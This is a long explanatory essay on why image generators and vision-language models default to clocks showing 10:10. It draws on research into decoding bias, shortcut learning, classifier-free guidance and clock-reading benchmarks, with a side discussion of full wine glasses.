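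Some models have decoding rules that favour the majority even at a temperature of 1. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. At each step LLaDA, an open model of this type, proposes a word for every blank and by default keeps the most probable ones. If "he" has a probability of 60% and "she" 40%, LLaDA is less likely to keep a proposed "she" than a proposed "he". They estimated that this multiplies the odds in favour of the likelier word by about 2.3, which would lower the probability of "she" from 40% to about 22%.

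The order in which LLaDA fills the blanks also matters. In stories about a manager, the model gave a woman a 66% probability, but the default settings produced a woman in only 21% of stories. Favouring the likelier option could not have caused this, because that option was a woman. Che and colleagues found that filling the most certain blanks first tends to produce wording that suggests a man before the first pronoun appears. Filling more blanks at each step, which makes the model faster, strengthened the effect. Someone who saw only the finished stories would probably blame the model's training.

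Guidance can have a comparable effect in image generators, and preference tuning can concentrate a language model's probabilities before decoding begins.

### Shortcuts and simple features

The derivation above assumes that a model weighs all the information in its input correctly. Trained networks often rely instead on shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general.

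In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance. It had learned where the shapes were, not what they looked like. Either rule would have fitted the training pictures, and nothing in them showed which one the researchers wanted.

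A network may prefer a rule because it is simpler than the alternatives. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes tests in which any one of several features was enough to give the right answer every time. The networks relied entirely on the simplest feature, and changing the others did not affect their answers.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues tested whether a network would use an easy feature over a more reliable one. They invented a task with two classes, in which each example contained two hidden numbers. The sign of the "core" number indicated the right class 90% of the time. The "shortcut" number was never more reliable than that, and was usually less so. The researchers made each input by multiplying each number by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space and adding the results.

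The researchers could then make the shortcut easier to pick up by multiplying its part of the input by a larger factor. This makes the shortcut more prominent without changing how much information it carries, so the factor would not affect a classifier that used the information perfectly.

The researchers trained the networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on 900 combinations of the two numbers, including many in which the core and the shortcut pointed to different classes. They scored how far each network followed the shortcut rather than the core. Even the statistically best classifier for the same data would make some use of the shortcut, so they subtracted its score from the network's. The result, which they call shortcut bias, ranges from −1 to +1, and zero means that the network relies on the shortcut as much as the best classifier does. They averaged the results over 10 runs.

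When the two numbers were equally reliable, the networks favoured the one that was easier to pick up (the shortcut) over the other (the core). When the shortcut was strong enough relative to the core, they favoured it even if it was less reliable, and one network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. In a further test, where the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core, deeper networks showed more bias than shallow ones. Networks that could only add and scale their inputs showed relatively little bias, but it grew when the researchers added the nonlinear steps that almost all modern networks use between layers.

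The researchers found the same effect in images. A standard image classifier had to choose between two classes using the colours of a circle and a square. It relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the class better. Another classifier, trained to identify birds, relied on the background more than the best possible classifier would. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved the classifier's accuracy on birds in unusual surroundings.

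These results qualify the earlier conclusion that the default is optimal for the training distribution. It is optimal for a model that extracts little information from the picture, but the network may extract little because it has learned to rely on an easier feature. In a watch advert, the lighting, metal case and plain background fill most of the frame, while the hands are two thin lines. A network might well learn to associate that general look with 10:10 before it learns anything about the angles of the hands. This is an extrapolation, because Hermann and colleagues did not test clocks.

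### Why the default persists

A model that always answers 10:10 misreads clocks that show any other time, but those errors give it a weaker push to learn to read the hands than one might expect.

The more one time dominates the training data, the less a model can reduce its loss by learning to read the hands. If all 720 times were equally common, a model that knew only their frequencies would have a loss of $\log_2 720$, or about 9.5 bits per clock. If half the clocks show 10:10 and the rest are spread evenly over the other times, the loss is 5.7 bits. If 90% show 10:10, it is only 1.4 bits. A model that read every clock perfectly would have a loss of zero, so these figures are also the most that learning to read the hands could reduce the loss. In the most skewed collection, a model that knows only the frequencies already has a loss about 85% lower than the 9.5 bits for evenly spread times.

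The saving also applies only to examples in which the time matters. Learning the angles of the hands doesn't help a model predict the many watch captions that leave out the time. Aboulalaâ shows that the total loss weights each context by how often it occurs, so if one training example in 100,000 asked for the time on a clock, saving 5.7 bits on each would reduce the average loss by less than 0.0001 bits per example.

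Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to estimate when a network will give up a simple rule for a better one. They treat learning as compression. The total cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe the rule itself, plus the extra bits needed to record the right answers because the rule predicts them imperfectly. The second part grows with the number of training examples, so a complicated but accurate rule becomes worthwhile only when there are enough of them. For clocks, the switch would come at

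$$N^* = \frac{K_{\text{angles}} - K_{\text{default}}}{D_{\text{default}} - D_{\text{angles}}}$$

where $K$ is the cost of describing a rule and $D$ is its extra cost per example. Suppose that the rule for reading hand angles takes 40,000 more bits to describe than the default (an invented figure) and makes no errors. With evenly spread times, the model would switch after about 4,200 clocks. If half the clocks show 10:10, it would need about 7,000, and if 90% do, about 28,000.

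Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of handwritten digits. The networks had to classify each digit as smaller or larger than 5, and the digit's colour gave a simpler but less reliable clue than its shape. Networks trained on little data relied on colour, but with more data they relied on shape. The researchers also varied how reliable the clues were and, in a second set-up, how complex they were. The dataset size at which the networks switched closely matched the theory's predictions, with a correlation of 0.976. However, the test used features that were easy to separate, and the networks changed over gradually rather than suddenly as the theory predicts, so it would be a mistake to read the clock figures as forecasts.

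The order in which a network learns things can delay the switch further. With cross-entropy, each example produces a smaller correction as the probability of the right answer approaches 1. Once the model gives 10:10 a probability of 99% for a typical advert, that advert produces almost no further correction, so the model learns almost nothing from it about where the hands are. Researchers call this gradient starvation. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes it in image classifiers, which learn broad, smooth patterns first and then have little error left from which to learn finer detail.

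Clocks showing other times still produce large corrections, but a network can reduce those errors by memorising individual pictures. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) reports an experiment in which one feature always gave the right answer and an easier one usually did. The network used the easier feature and memorised the examples where that feature failed. Its final training loss was around one billionth, so training had not stalled. A model that memorised the time on a famous photograph of Big Ben would lower its loss in the same way, without getting better at reading other clocks.

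### What to expect from larger models

On this account, the default may persist as models grow. When the request or picture clearly specifies a time, more varied data and a better vision encoder should help, because they strengthen the evidence and make learning the angles of the clock hands more useful. But when the input gives no time, a better-trained model should match the training frequencies more closely, including the excess of 10:10.

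Cazzaniga's results for current image generators are consistent with both predictions. Two generators drew every requested time correctly, but most dials still showed 10:10 when the prompt gave no time.

More data of the same kind may not help much. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that shortcuts survive in very large datasets because the same skews run through all the data. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) bases its conclusion on an audit of 194 models, which compared each model's design with its accuracy on the groups of pictures it handled worst. Marty and colleagues found that extra data can do harm. They added small watermarks to pictures of digits, and the watermarks predicted the answer only in the training data. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the digit's shape, while networks trained on much more learned the watermarks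 instead.

Hermann and colleagues found more shortcut bias in deeper networks, but they kept the dataset fixed, whereas developers usually increase network size and data together. Marty and colleagues suggest that broad pre-training could make complicated rules easier to learn later, since the network already has some of the necessary parts. If so, a large pre-trained model might need fewer examples of clocks than a small one to learn to read the hands.

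### Errors that frequency does not explain

Some regular errors, such as swapping the hour and minute hands, have little to do with common answers. The clock-reading system that Yang and colleagues built also swapped them, reading 10:31 as 6:51. A person would notice that the hour hand should be close to the 7 at 6:51, but the system could not check this.

In a text example from Kalai and colleagues, the language model DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though the word has only one. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and answered correctly. The researchers assume that the two models had similar training data, and conclude that V3 failed mainly because of its limited ability to do the task. Language models receive the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE"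 and "K", rather than as separate letters.

Rarity can also make a model wrong without pulling it towards any particular answer. When Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. A model can't work out a birthday from other facts. The researchers show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, though this doesn't predict which wrong dates it will give.

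The preference for simple features has exceptions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that networks tend to represent simple, common and early-learned features more strongly than others. But some image classifiers that learned colour first still ended up relying on shape.

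## Why image generators draw ten past ten when asked for another time

When a prompt gives no time, an image generator can default to the most common one in its training data. It is less obvious why a prompt that asks for 2:35 still often produces a clock showing ten past ten.

### From words to hands

Stable Diffusion, Flux and other diffusion models first pass the request through a text encoder, which splits the words into tokens ("2:35" may become "2", ":" and "35") and turns each one into a list of numbers that also depends on the neighbouring tokens. The generator then starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. Güzelant and colleagues used 50 steps for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 28 for Flux.1. At every step, the generator uses the encoded words to update each region of the unfinished picture. Each word's influence varies by region, so "brass" can change a clock's rim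 without changing the wall behind it.

The early steps mostly set the layout, and the later ones sharpen what is already there. If two faint lines begin to form near the 10 and the 2, the next steps will usually sharpen them rather than move them.

Most diffusion models follow a prompt only loosely unless the software strengthens it with guidance. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans described the standard method in 2022. During training, the developer blanks out the caption for some of the pictures, so that the same network learns to estimate noise both with and without a request. When someone uses the generator, the software obtains both estimates at each step and exaggerates the difference between them:

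$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

As before, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise estimate, $z_t$ the noisy picture, $t$ the step and $c$ the encoded request. The blank caption is $\varnothing$, and $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w = 1$ the two blank estimates cancel, and the request has its ordinary strength. Güzelant and colleagues used a scale of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4.5 for version 3.5.

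The effect on a clock is easier to see in terms of probabilities. Apart from its sign and scale, a noise estimate gives the direction in which the noisy picture becomes more probable. By Bayes' rule, the ratio $p(z_t \mid c)/p(z_t)$ is proportional to $p(c \mid z_t)$, the probability of the caption given the picture. The part of the formula in brackets therefore moves the picture towards ones that make the caption more probable, and each guided step as a whole moves it towards higher values of

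$$\log p(z_t) + w \log p(c \mid z_t)$$

If the model has learned that the words "2:35" go with certain angles, turning the hands of a half-formed clock towards those angles, with everything else unchanged, raises the second term. If the model never learned this, the caption is equally probable at every angle, so the second term's slope is zero as the hands turn, and multiplying it by 7.5 still gives zero. The request can still produce a brass clock on a kitchen wall, but only the first term affects the hands, and that term favours 10:10.

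Guidance does help when the model has learned a little. Take again prior odds of 719 to 1 in favour of 10:10 over 2:35, and suppose the model assigns the caption "2:35" twice as much probability when the hands are at 2:35 as when they are at 10:10. A guidance scale of 7.5 turns that factor of 2 into $2^{7.5}$, or about 181, so 10:10 still leads by about 4 to 1. If the factor is 3, guidance raises it to about 3,800, and 2:35 leads by about 5 to 1. (The rule holds for each noisy step but only roughly for finished pictures, so these figures are illustrative.) A modest improvement in what the model has learned could therefore be enough to make a generator that usually fails draw the right time in most pictures.

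Guidance may also make the default stronger, because it amplifies every feature associated with the prompt. If the phrase "luxury watch, product photo" is 1.5 times as common in captions of pictures at 10:10 as in captions of other pictures, a guidance scale of 7.5 multiplies the odds of 10:10 by about 21. Running one generator at several guidance scales would test this, but Güzelant and colleagues kept each model at its usual setting.

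### How little the requested time changes

Some diffusion models appear to have learned almost nothing about how a written time relates to the position of a clock's hands. If the hands in the images are unrelated to the requested time, their average error over the 48 quarter-hours is 90 degrees, wherever they point. Güzelant and colleagues used three automatic clock readers to measure the errors of four open models (Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1), and the averages all fell between 87.8 and 91.9 degrees.

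The four models also drew the requested time about as often as random guessing would. A generator that picked a time at random would get both hands within 6 degrees of the request in about 0.4% of pictures, and the models scored between 0% and 0.9%. Three people who read 40 of the pictures found none correct, although they could not read many of the dials.

Accuracy stayed below 1% when Güzelant and colleagues reworded the prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1, replacing the time with a description of the hands, such as an hour hand pointing just past 1 and a minute hand pointing at 3. They had also given the models a negative prompt, text that replaces the blank caption in the guidance formula and pushes the picture away from whatever it describes. It included "wrong hands", but this can help only if the model has learned which hands are wrong for the time requested.

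Fine-tuning the same model on clock pictures with the time given only as text also left accuracy below 1%, so a lack of labelled clocks can't be the whole explanation. Güzelant and colleagues did not retrain the text encoder, so the numbers it produces for "2:35" may be hard to convert into angles for the clock hands.

The same four models also failed when asked for a specific fraction of a pizza or pie. They tended to draw a whole one or a conventional slice, and the fraction they drew had almost no correlation with the fraction requested. About 20% of the pictures came within 10 percentage points of the request, a rate a generator could achieve by drawing half a pizza every time.

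Commercial generators have also defaulted to 10:10. In a sample of 100 pictures that Google's Gemini Nano Banana made from varied requests, Güzelant and colleagues found that 47% of the readable clocks showed 10:10. In an older and much smaller test, Analytics India Magazine asked DALL-E 3 for a clock at 6:30 and got two pictures, both showing 10:10.

### Generators built on language models

In some newer generators, a large language model does more than encode the prompt. In one design, it predicts the picture as a sequence of tokens, much as it predicts text. In another, it processes the request and passes its internal numbers to a diffusion network, which draws the picture. Both designs can use what the model learned from ordinary text. For instance, a language model can work out that 2:35 puts the minute hand at 210 degrees and the hour hand at 77.5.

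This differs from having a separate language model rewrite the prompt, as ChatGPT did for DALL-E 3. Rewriting can add missing details, but it can't make the diffusion model connect a description of clock hands with their angles.

OpenAI has published little about how its current image generators work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* covered the launch of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the next version's training data only in general terms and does not explain the model's design. The safety tests it reports suggest that the model has some of a language model's abilities. OpenAI gave the model questions about biology and cybersecurity and had it draw pictures showing its written working and a final answer.

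A model can work out the right answer in text and still draw the wrong picture. *UReason* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason before they draw, includes a request for a cup of iced coffee after the customer has drunk it. The model correctly reasoned that only melting ice should remain and wrote a new prompt describing the cup as "empty except for the ice", but then drew brown liquid in it. The researchers suspect that the model's priors outweighed the instruction. Similarly, an image generator could calculate the angles of both clock hands correctly and still draw ten past ten.

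### Three clocks in every picture

Cazzaniga's October 2026 preprint has the widest comparison of generators on this task. It covers 52 models on Magnific, a commercial platform that offers generators from many companies.

Each prompt asked for three identical clocks side by side, in the same words except for the part about the time. The first prompt gave no time. The second gave the times 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in digits, from left to right. The third described the position of the hands relative to the numerals. On the first clock, for example, the hour hand was seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3 and the minute hand was exactly at the 7. The fourth used the same description and attached a drawing of the dials with the hands in place, with an instruction to take only the angles and their order from the drawing.

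All 52 models received the prompt that specified no time, but only the 20 that Cazzaniga classed as current received the other versions. Two of those 20 could not accept a drawing as input. Each current model made nine images for each version it could accept.

Two AI readers then read the clocks from coded copies of 1,799 images, without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. They agreed on 96.0% of the dials in the main study and 97.3% in a replication. A third reader and Cazzaniga settled the disagreements.

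When the prompt didn't request a time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. The current models set all three clocks to the requested times in 34% of the images when the prompt used digits, 30% when it described the hands in words, and 75% when it included the drawing.

Describing the hands therefore gave no measurable benefit over digits. The estimated difference was −4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −10 to +1). Slightly more individual dials were right with the description (46% against 43%), but the generators also swapped the two hands more often (8% of dials against 5%). In the 18 models that could accept a drawing, providing one raised the share of fully correct images by 37 points over digits (interval 28 to 45).

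Asking for a time weakened the default. Among the current models, the share of dials showing 10:10 fell from 74% with no time requested to 25% with the time in digits and 5% with the drawing. With digits, another 23% of dials had errors that fitted none of Cazzaniga's named types, and the default accounted for less than half of all mistakes.

### The spread between models

All three dials were right in 34% of images, compared with the roughly 8% expected if every model had got 43% of its dials right at random. The figure was higher because some models were nearly always right and others nearly always wrong. With digits, three of the 20 current models got all nine images right, and 11 got none. The table shows nine of the models, chosen to cover the range.

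| Model (developer) | Dials at 10:10 with no time requested, out of 27 | Digits: images fully right, out of 9 | Words: images fully right, out of 9 | Words and drawing: images fully right, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst (OpenAI) | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT 2.5 Flare (OpenAI) | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro (ByteDance) | 24 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Qwen Image 3.0 Pro (Alibaba) | 27 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
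| MAI Image 2.5 (Microsoft) | 27 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 (Ideogram) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Flux.2 Pro (Black Forest Labs) | 27 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 24 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Krea 2 (Krea) | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two models that drew every requested time were a month old when the study was done. OpenAI announced them on 8 September in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Flare is the smaller of the two, according to OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide*, so drawing the right time does not seem to require the largest model in a family.

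At the other extreme, MAI Image 2.5, Flux.2 Pro and Flux.2 Max set every dial to 10:10, whether the prompt gave no time, a time in digits or a description. One would expect this if guidance had nothing to amplify, but Cazzaniga could not see how these models work.

When the prompt gave no time, Seedream 5 Pro drew 10:10 on 24 of 27 dials and Ideogram 4.5 did so on only 6 of 27. But when the prompt gave a time in digits, Seedream got all nine images right, while Ideogram got none fully right. So a model that strongly defaults to 10:10 can still draw another time if it has learned how the digits correspond to the positions of the hands. Weakening the default would not be enough to fix a model that hasn't learned this.

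OpenAI's older models also show that the default does not fade steadily from one version to the next. When the prompt gave no time, the model labelled "GPT" on Magnific set all nine of its dials to 10:10, GPT 1.5 set none, and GPT 2 set four. Nine dials are too few for a firm estimate, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between nine and none.

Cazzaniga repeated the test on another platform, Higgsfield, with the 12 current models available on both. All three clocks were right in 54% of images with digits, 50% with words and 81% with the drawing. The scores were higher mostly because Higgsfield lacked several of the weakest models. The drawing helped Ideogram 4.5 more than it had on Magnific (17 of 18 images were right) and the newer Flux.3 less (8 of 18, against 7 of 9 on Magnific), so results for single models need some caution.

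### What the drawing changes

The drawing makes the task much easier because it already shows where the hands should go. A generator that succeeds with it can copy the angles of the hands, but may not have learned to calculate them from a time.

MAI Image 2.5 got no images right with words but all nine right with the drawing, so it can draw clock hands at angles other than those of 10:10. Its problem is most likely in turning words into angles. Krea 2 got no images right even with the drawing, and may be unable to copy the angles or to use a drawing in this way.

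The same explanation fits the pilot images that had the requested time written on the dial but the hands at 10:10. Training captions sometimes quote words visible in the picture, which would teach a model to draw lettering that matches the prompt, but they almost never give the time the hands show.

The drawing may also have helped for reasons unrelated to the angles. Some models copied its flat, simple style, and a plainer dial may be easier for them to draw correctly or for the AI readers to read. Cazzaniga proposes several controls for a later study, including a drawing with no hands and one in the photographic style of the requested clock. If a drawing with no hands also improved the results, the angles could not be the whole reason.

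To get a clock showing 2:35, it is more practical to attach a sketch than to reword the prompt. OpenAI's current generator has a feature called Sketch, which lets users draw inside ChatGPT and use the drawing as a guide.

### How far to trust the figures

The study is a single-author preprint, and no one has yet checked a random sample of the readings by eye. The readings came from vision-language models, which have trouble with clocks and can also be biased towards 10:10. But the models didn't read every clock as 10:10, since their readings matched the requested time in every GPT 2.5 image. Shared mistakes are more likely on distorted dials, where two models could give the same wrong time. Cazzaniga has released the images and raw readings, so others can check them.

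The prompts were all in English and used only three times and one style of drawing, so the study doesn't show how well the generators would do across the whole dial. The 67% figure gives more weight to the current models because each of them made nine images with no time requested, while each older model made three. The study also didn't test where the default comes from.

### The full wine glass

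Image generators had similar trouble drawing a full glass of wine. On 24 October 2024, a Reddit user challenged others to make ChatGPT produce one, and the thread drew more than 950 reactions by the next day. Numerama's *Ivre, l'IA générative ne sait pas bien générer des verres de vin* (2024) reports that its journalists tried DALL-E and Midjourney and always got glasses about half full, however they phrased the request. A few Reddit users posted pictures that looked right, though others suspected one showed an empty glass with a red tint.

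The usual explanation for the half-filled wine glasses is the same as for clocks. People rarely fill a wine glass to the brim, so photographs of full ones are rare. Liverpool Hope University's *In vino veritas est intelligentiae artificialis?* attributes the half-filled glasses to the statistics of the training images. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, for glasses or clocks, by changing only the training data.

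People have tried several workarounds. In *Why Can't ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person used a selection tool to edit part of the picture and needed several changes to get close. Rapidata's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses* reports that "completely full" and "filled to the brim" gave similar results. The company, which sells human ratings of AI output, then trained Stable Diffusion on judgements of which of two pictures was better, and the glasses became fuller. dogud's *full-wine-glass* offers a version of Flux fine-tuned on a small number of photographs of brimming glasses.

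In one of Rapidata's training runs, the model learned to draw full glasses, but the liquid looked more like beer than wine. Rapidata suggests that a glass full of beer is easier for these models to draw than one full of wine. This would make sense if the models had learned what "full" means from beer glasses, which people fill to the top, and had trouble applying it to wine. A single run is weak evidence, but it fits the finding that models handle unusual pairs of familiar concepts worse than common ones.

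This may also be why generators seem to have overcome the wine problem sooner than the clock problem. Captions for beer, coffee and bathtubs all use the word "full" to mean filled to the top, and a model can combine that with what it has learned about wine glasses. The digits "2:35" rarely appear with a picture of a clock showing that time, and the generator has to draw two hands at related angles rather than a single wine level.

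By 2025 the results depended on the generator. Rapidata found that Flux and Gemini 2.5 Flash still failed, while OpenAI's GPT-4o drew glasses almost full and sometimes full to the brim. A later post in *Why Can’t ChatGPT* suggested closing the thread because OpenAI's new image model had solved the problem.

There is less evidence about the generators of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Full Glass of Wine* keeps the request as an informal test, but it shows pictures without scores. In *Follow Up*, a user of Google's Nano Banana 2 reports that a request for a "full glass of wine" still left space at the top, but adds that most restaurants would call such a glass full. A half-full glass is therefore a clear error only if the prompt mentions the brim, whereas a clock at 10:10 is always wrong when the prompt asks for 2:35.

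Other requests for objects in unusual states show a similar mix of progress and failure. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) gives examples of commercial generators getting an object's state wrong, and recommends better training and captions. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), ChatGPT correctly drew a violin with strings but no bridge in July 2025, after failing all three attempts in November 2024. But when asked for a coffee cup with many holes and told that the coffee would stream out, it drew holes through the sides of the cup and left it full of coffee.

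## Why models that read images misreport the time

Vision-language models misread most of the clocks in tests from 2025, and many of them answered "10:10" far more often than the clocks showed it. Some models rarely gave that answer but still got the time wrong.

### From two hands to a time

To read an analogue clock, a person or a model has to find the dial, find the hands, decide which is the hour hand and which the minute hand, and turn the two angles into a time. At $h$ hours and $m$ minutes, the hands stand at

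$$\theta_h = 30h + \frac{m}{2}, \qquad \theta_m = 6m$$

degrees clockwise from the 12, where 12 o'clock counts as $h = 0$. The hour hand moves 30 degrees in an hour, or half a degree in a minute.

At 2:35 the hour hand is at 77.5 degrees and the minute hand is at 210. A reader who identifies the hands correctly divides 210 by 6 to get 35 minutes, and sees that 77.5 lies between 60 and 90, so the hour is 2. Swapping the hands gives an hour of 7 (210/30) and about 13 minutes (77.5/6). The resulting time, 7:13, is wrong by more than four and a half hours.

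The exact position of the hour hand exposes the swap, because it also contains the minutes:

$$m = 2\,(\theta_h \bmod 30)$$

Here "mod 30" means the degrees left over after subtracting the whole hours, at 30 degrees each. When the hands are identified correctly, the hour hand's 77.5 degrees leave 17.5, which doubles to 35 and matches the minute hand. If the hands are swapped, the supposed hour hand is at 210 degrees, which leaves 0 and corresponds to 0 minutes past the hour, but the other hand points to 13 minutes. At a real 7:13, the hour hand would be 6.5 degrees past the 7.

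That difference is small. On a dial 200 pixels across with a 50-pixel hour hand, the tip of the hand would be less than 6 pixels out of place.

At some times, measuring the angles of the hands perfectly is not enough to read a clock, because swapping the hour and minute hands gives another possible time. A few seconds after 12:05, for example, the swapped hands show a time just after 1:00. To count these times, let the hour hand be at a fraction $x$ of a full turn, so that the minute hand is at $12x$, ignoring whole turns. The swapped hands show a possible time if multiplying the minute hand's position by 12 gives $x$, again ignoring whole turns. This means $144x$ and $x$ differ by a whole number, so $143x$ is whole, which happens at 143 moments in twelve hours. The hands coincide at 11 of these moments, and at the other 132 only their length or thickness can distinguish them.

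A reader can also confuse the hour and minute hands when swapping them gives a position close to a valid time. If the reader can judge the hour hand's angle only to within 3 degrees, they cannot rule out a swap at about a fifth of all times.

### How often models get the time right

*Lost in Time* (Saxena, Gema and Minervini, 2025) tested seven models on reading the time from 62 pictures of analogue clocks. The pictures included black dials, Roman numerals, arrow-shaped hands and clocks set exactly on the hour. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the time exactly. Google's Gemini 2.0 did best, with 14 correct answers (22.6%). OpenAI's GPT-4o got five right, and Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, got none.

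The size of the errors shows that some models were barely reading the clocks. An answer on a 12-hour dial can be off by at most six hours, so random guesses are off by three hours, or 180 minutes, on average. The three open models did no better than guessing, with average errors between 180 and 186 minutes. Gemini's average error was 108 minutes.

All seven models failed at 2:00, 4:00 and 5:00, though times on the hour should have been easy. Six of the seven got 12:00 right. Both hands point straight up at 12:00, so confusing them doesn't change the reading, but 12:00 may also just be a common answer. Saxena and colleagues noticed that some models tended to give a single default time.

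In September 2025, Safar launched ClockBench, a larger test with 180 clocks in 36 designs. Safar drew the clocks from scratch and keeps most of them private so that they don't end up in training data. The Decoder reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the first 11 models tested, read 13.3% of them correctly, compared with 89.1% for five people. The people's median error was three minutes, the best model's was an hour, and the weakest models' was around three hours. For 61.7% of the clocks, no model gave the right answer.

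ClockBench is harder than ordinary clock reading. Some dials are mirrored, and some show a date that the model must also report. Another 37 clocks show impossible times, which the model must recognise as impossible. But these features can't explain the gap between the models and the people, because the people were tested on the same clocks.

Scores have risen quickly since then. In early 2026, Popular Science reported a top score of 39.4%, which the ClockBench site lists for Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct, another Alibaba model. Stanford University's institute for AI research, Stanford HAI, then reported top scores of 50.6% in *Technical Performance* and 50.1% in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The latest reported figure is in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026), which says OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max led a leaderboard of 36 models in mid-September with 66.7%. People scored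 90.7%.

Part of the rise seems to come from a change in scoring. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3% at launch but 18.9% on the later leaderboard. The launch scores all correspond to a whole number of clocks out of 143, the number that show possible times, whereas the later scores fit whole numbers out of 180. (Likewise, Stanford's 50.6% would be 91 clocks out of 180, while 50.1% fits no whole number and may be a misprint.) It is therefore fairer to compare 66.7% with 18.9% than with 13.3%, and even on that basis the best score has more than tripled in a year.

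Cazzaniga's study of image generators also suggests that models have become better at reading clocks. Its two AI readers agreed too often to have been mostly guessing at random, although they may have shared some mistakes, and the generated clocks were large and shown from the front.

### Ten past ten on clocks that show another time

In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the clearest measurements of the 10:10 default in models that read clocks. They built MeasureBench, a set of 2,442 questions about measuring instruments, from rulers to water meters. They left out photographs of clocks at 10:10 and sampled the times for the computer-made clocks evenly from the whole dial, so "10:10" was almost always a wrong answer. The percentages they report correspond to 118 photographs of clocks and 270 computer-made ones.

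Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open model, answered "10:10" for 73% of the photographs, so it read at most about 27% of them correctly. The table gives the share of "10:10" answers for nine models, along with their accuracy on dials of every kind, including pressure gauges and speedometers.

| Model (developer) | "10:10" on photographed clocks | "10:10" on computer-made clocks | Photographed dials read correctly | Computer-made dials read correctly |
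|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (Alibaba) | 72.9% | 50.7% | 12.2% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 29.7% | 7.8% | 20.8% | 12.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 26.3% | 16.3% | 15.0% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (Alibaba) | 23.7% | 15.6% | 13.8% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (Alibaba) | 21.2% | 8.9% | 9.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 20.3% | 6.3% | 18.3% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 11.9% | 3.3% | 31.5% | 18.3% |
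| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0.8% | 1.1% | 12.1% | 6.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 0.0% | 1.9% | 8.2% | 5.5% |

A model that gives one answer 73% of the time doesn't necessarily assign it a probability of 73%, because decoding can exaggerate a small lead. A model that spreads its probability widely over the 720 possible times could give 10:10 a probability of a few per cent and still answer 10:10 for most clocks.

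Lin and colleagues think the default probably comes from adverts and product listings in the training data. A similar explanation would fit their finding that several models favoured round numbers when reading gauges.

### Which step fails

Models seem to have more trouble reading a dial than finding it. On MeasureBench, most models named the right unit for more than 90% of the photographs, so they usually recognised the kind of instrument, but even the best model gave the right value for only 31%.

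Turning angles into a time doesn't seem to be the difficulty either. The Decoder reports that when models read a clock correctly, they almost always answered ClockBench's questions about moving the hands or adding hours correctly too. The sample is small and favourable, since the best model at launch read only about 19 of the clocks correctly, but it shows that some models can do the arithmetic.

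Explaining the method also made little difference. Lin and colleagues gave three models step-by-step instructions for each type of instrument. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on photographs rose from 30.2% to 31.8%, GPT-5's rose by 0.1 percentage points, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's did not change. When the researchers showed three models an electricity meter with five small dials, all three correctly described how to read it but then misread almost every pointer.

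The remaining possible source of error is how the model reads the hands. It may detect them poorly, detect them well enough but default to a time that was common in its training data, or detect them but mistake one hand for another.

### The prior and the picture

The first two explanations are compatible. As the example with Bayes' rule showed, a strong prior can outweigh a clear picture only if the model extracts little information from the picture. The dispute is over how much each contributes.

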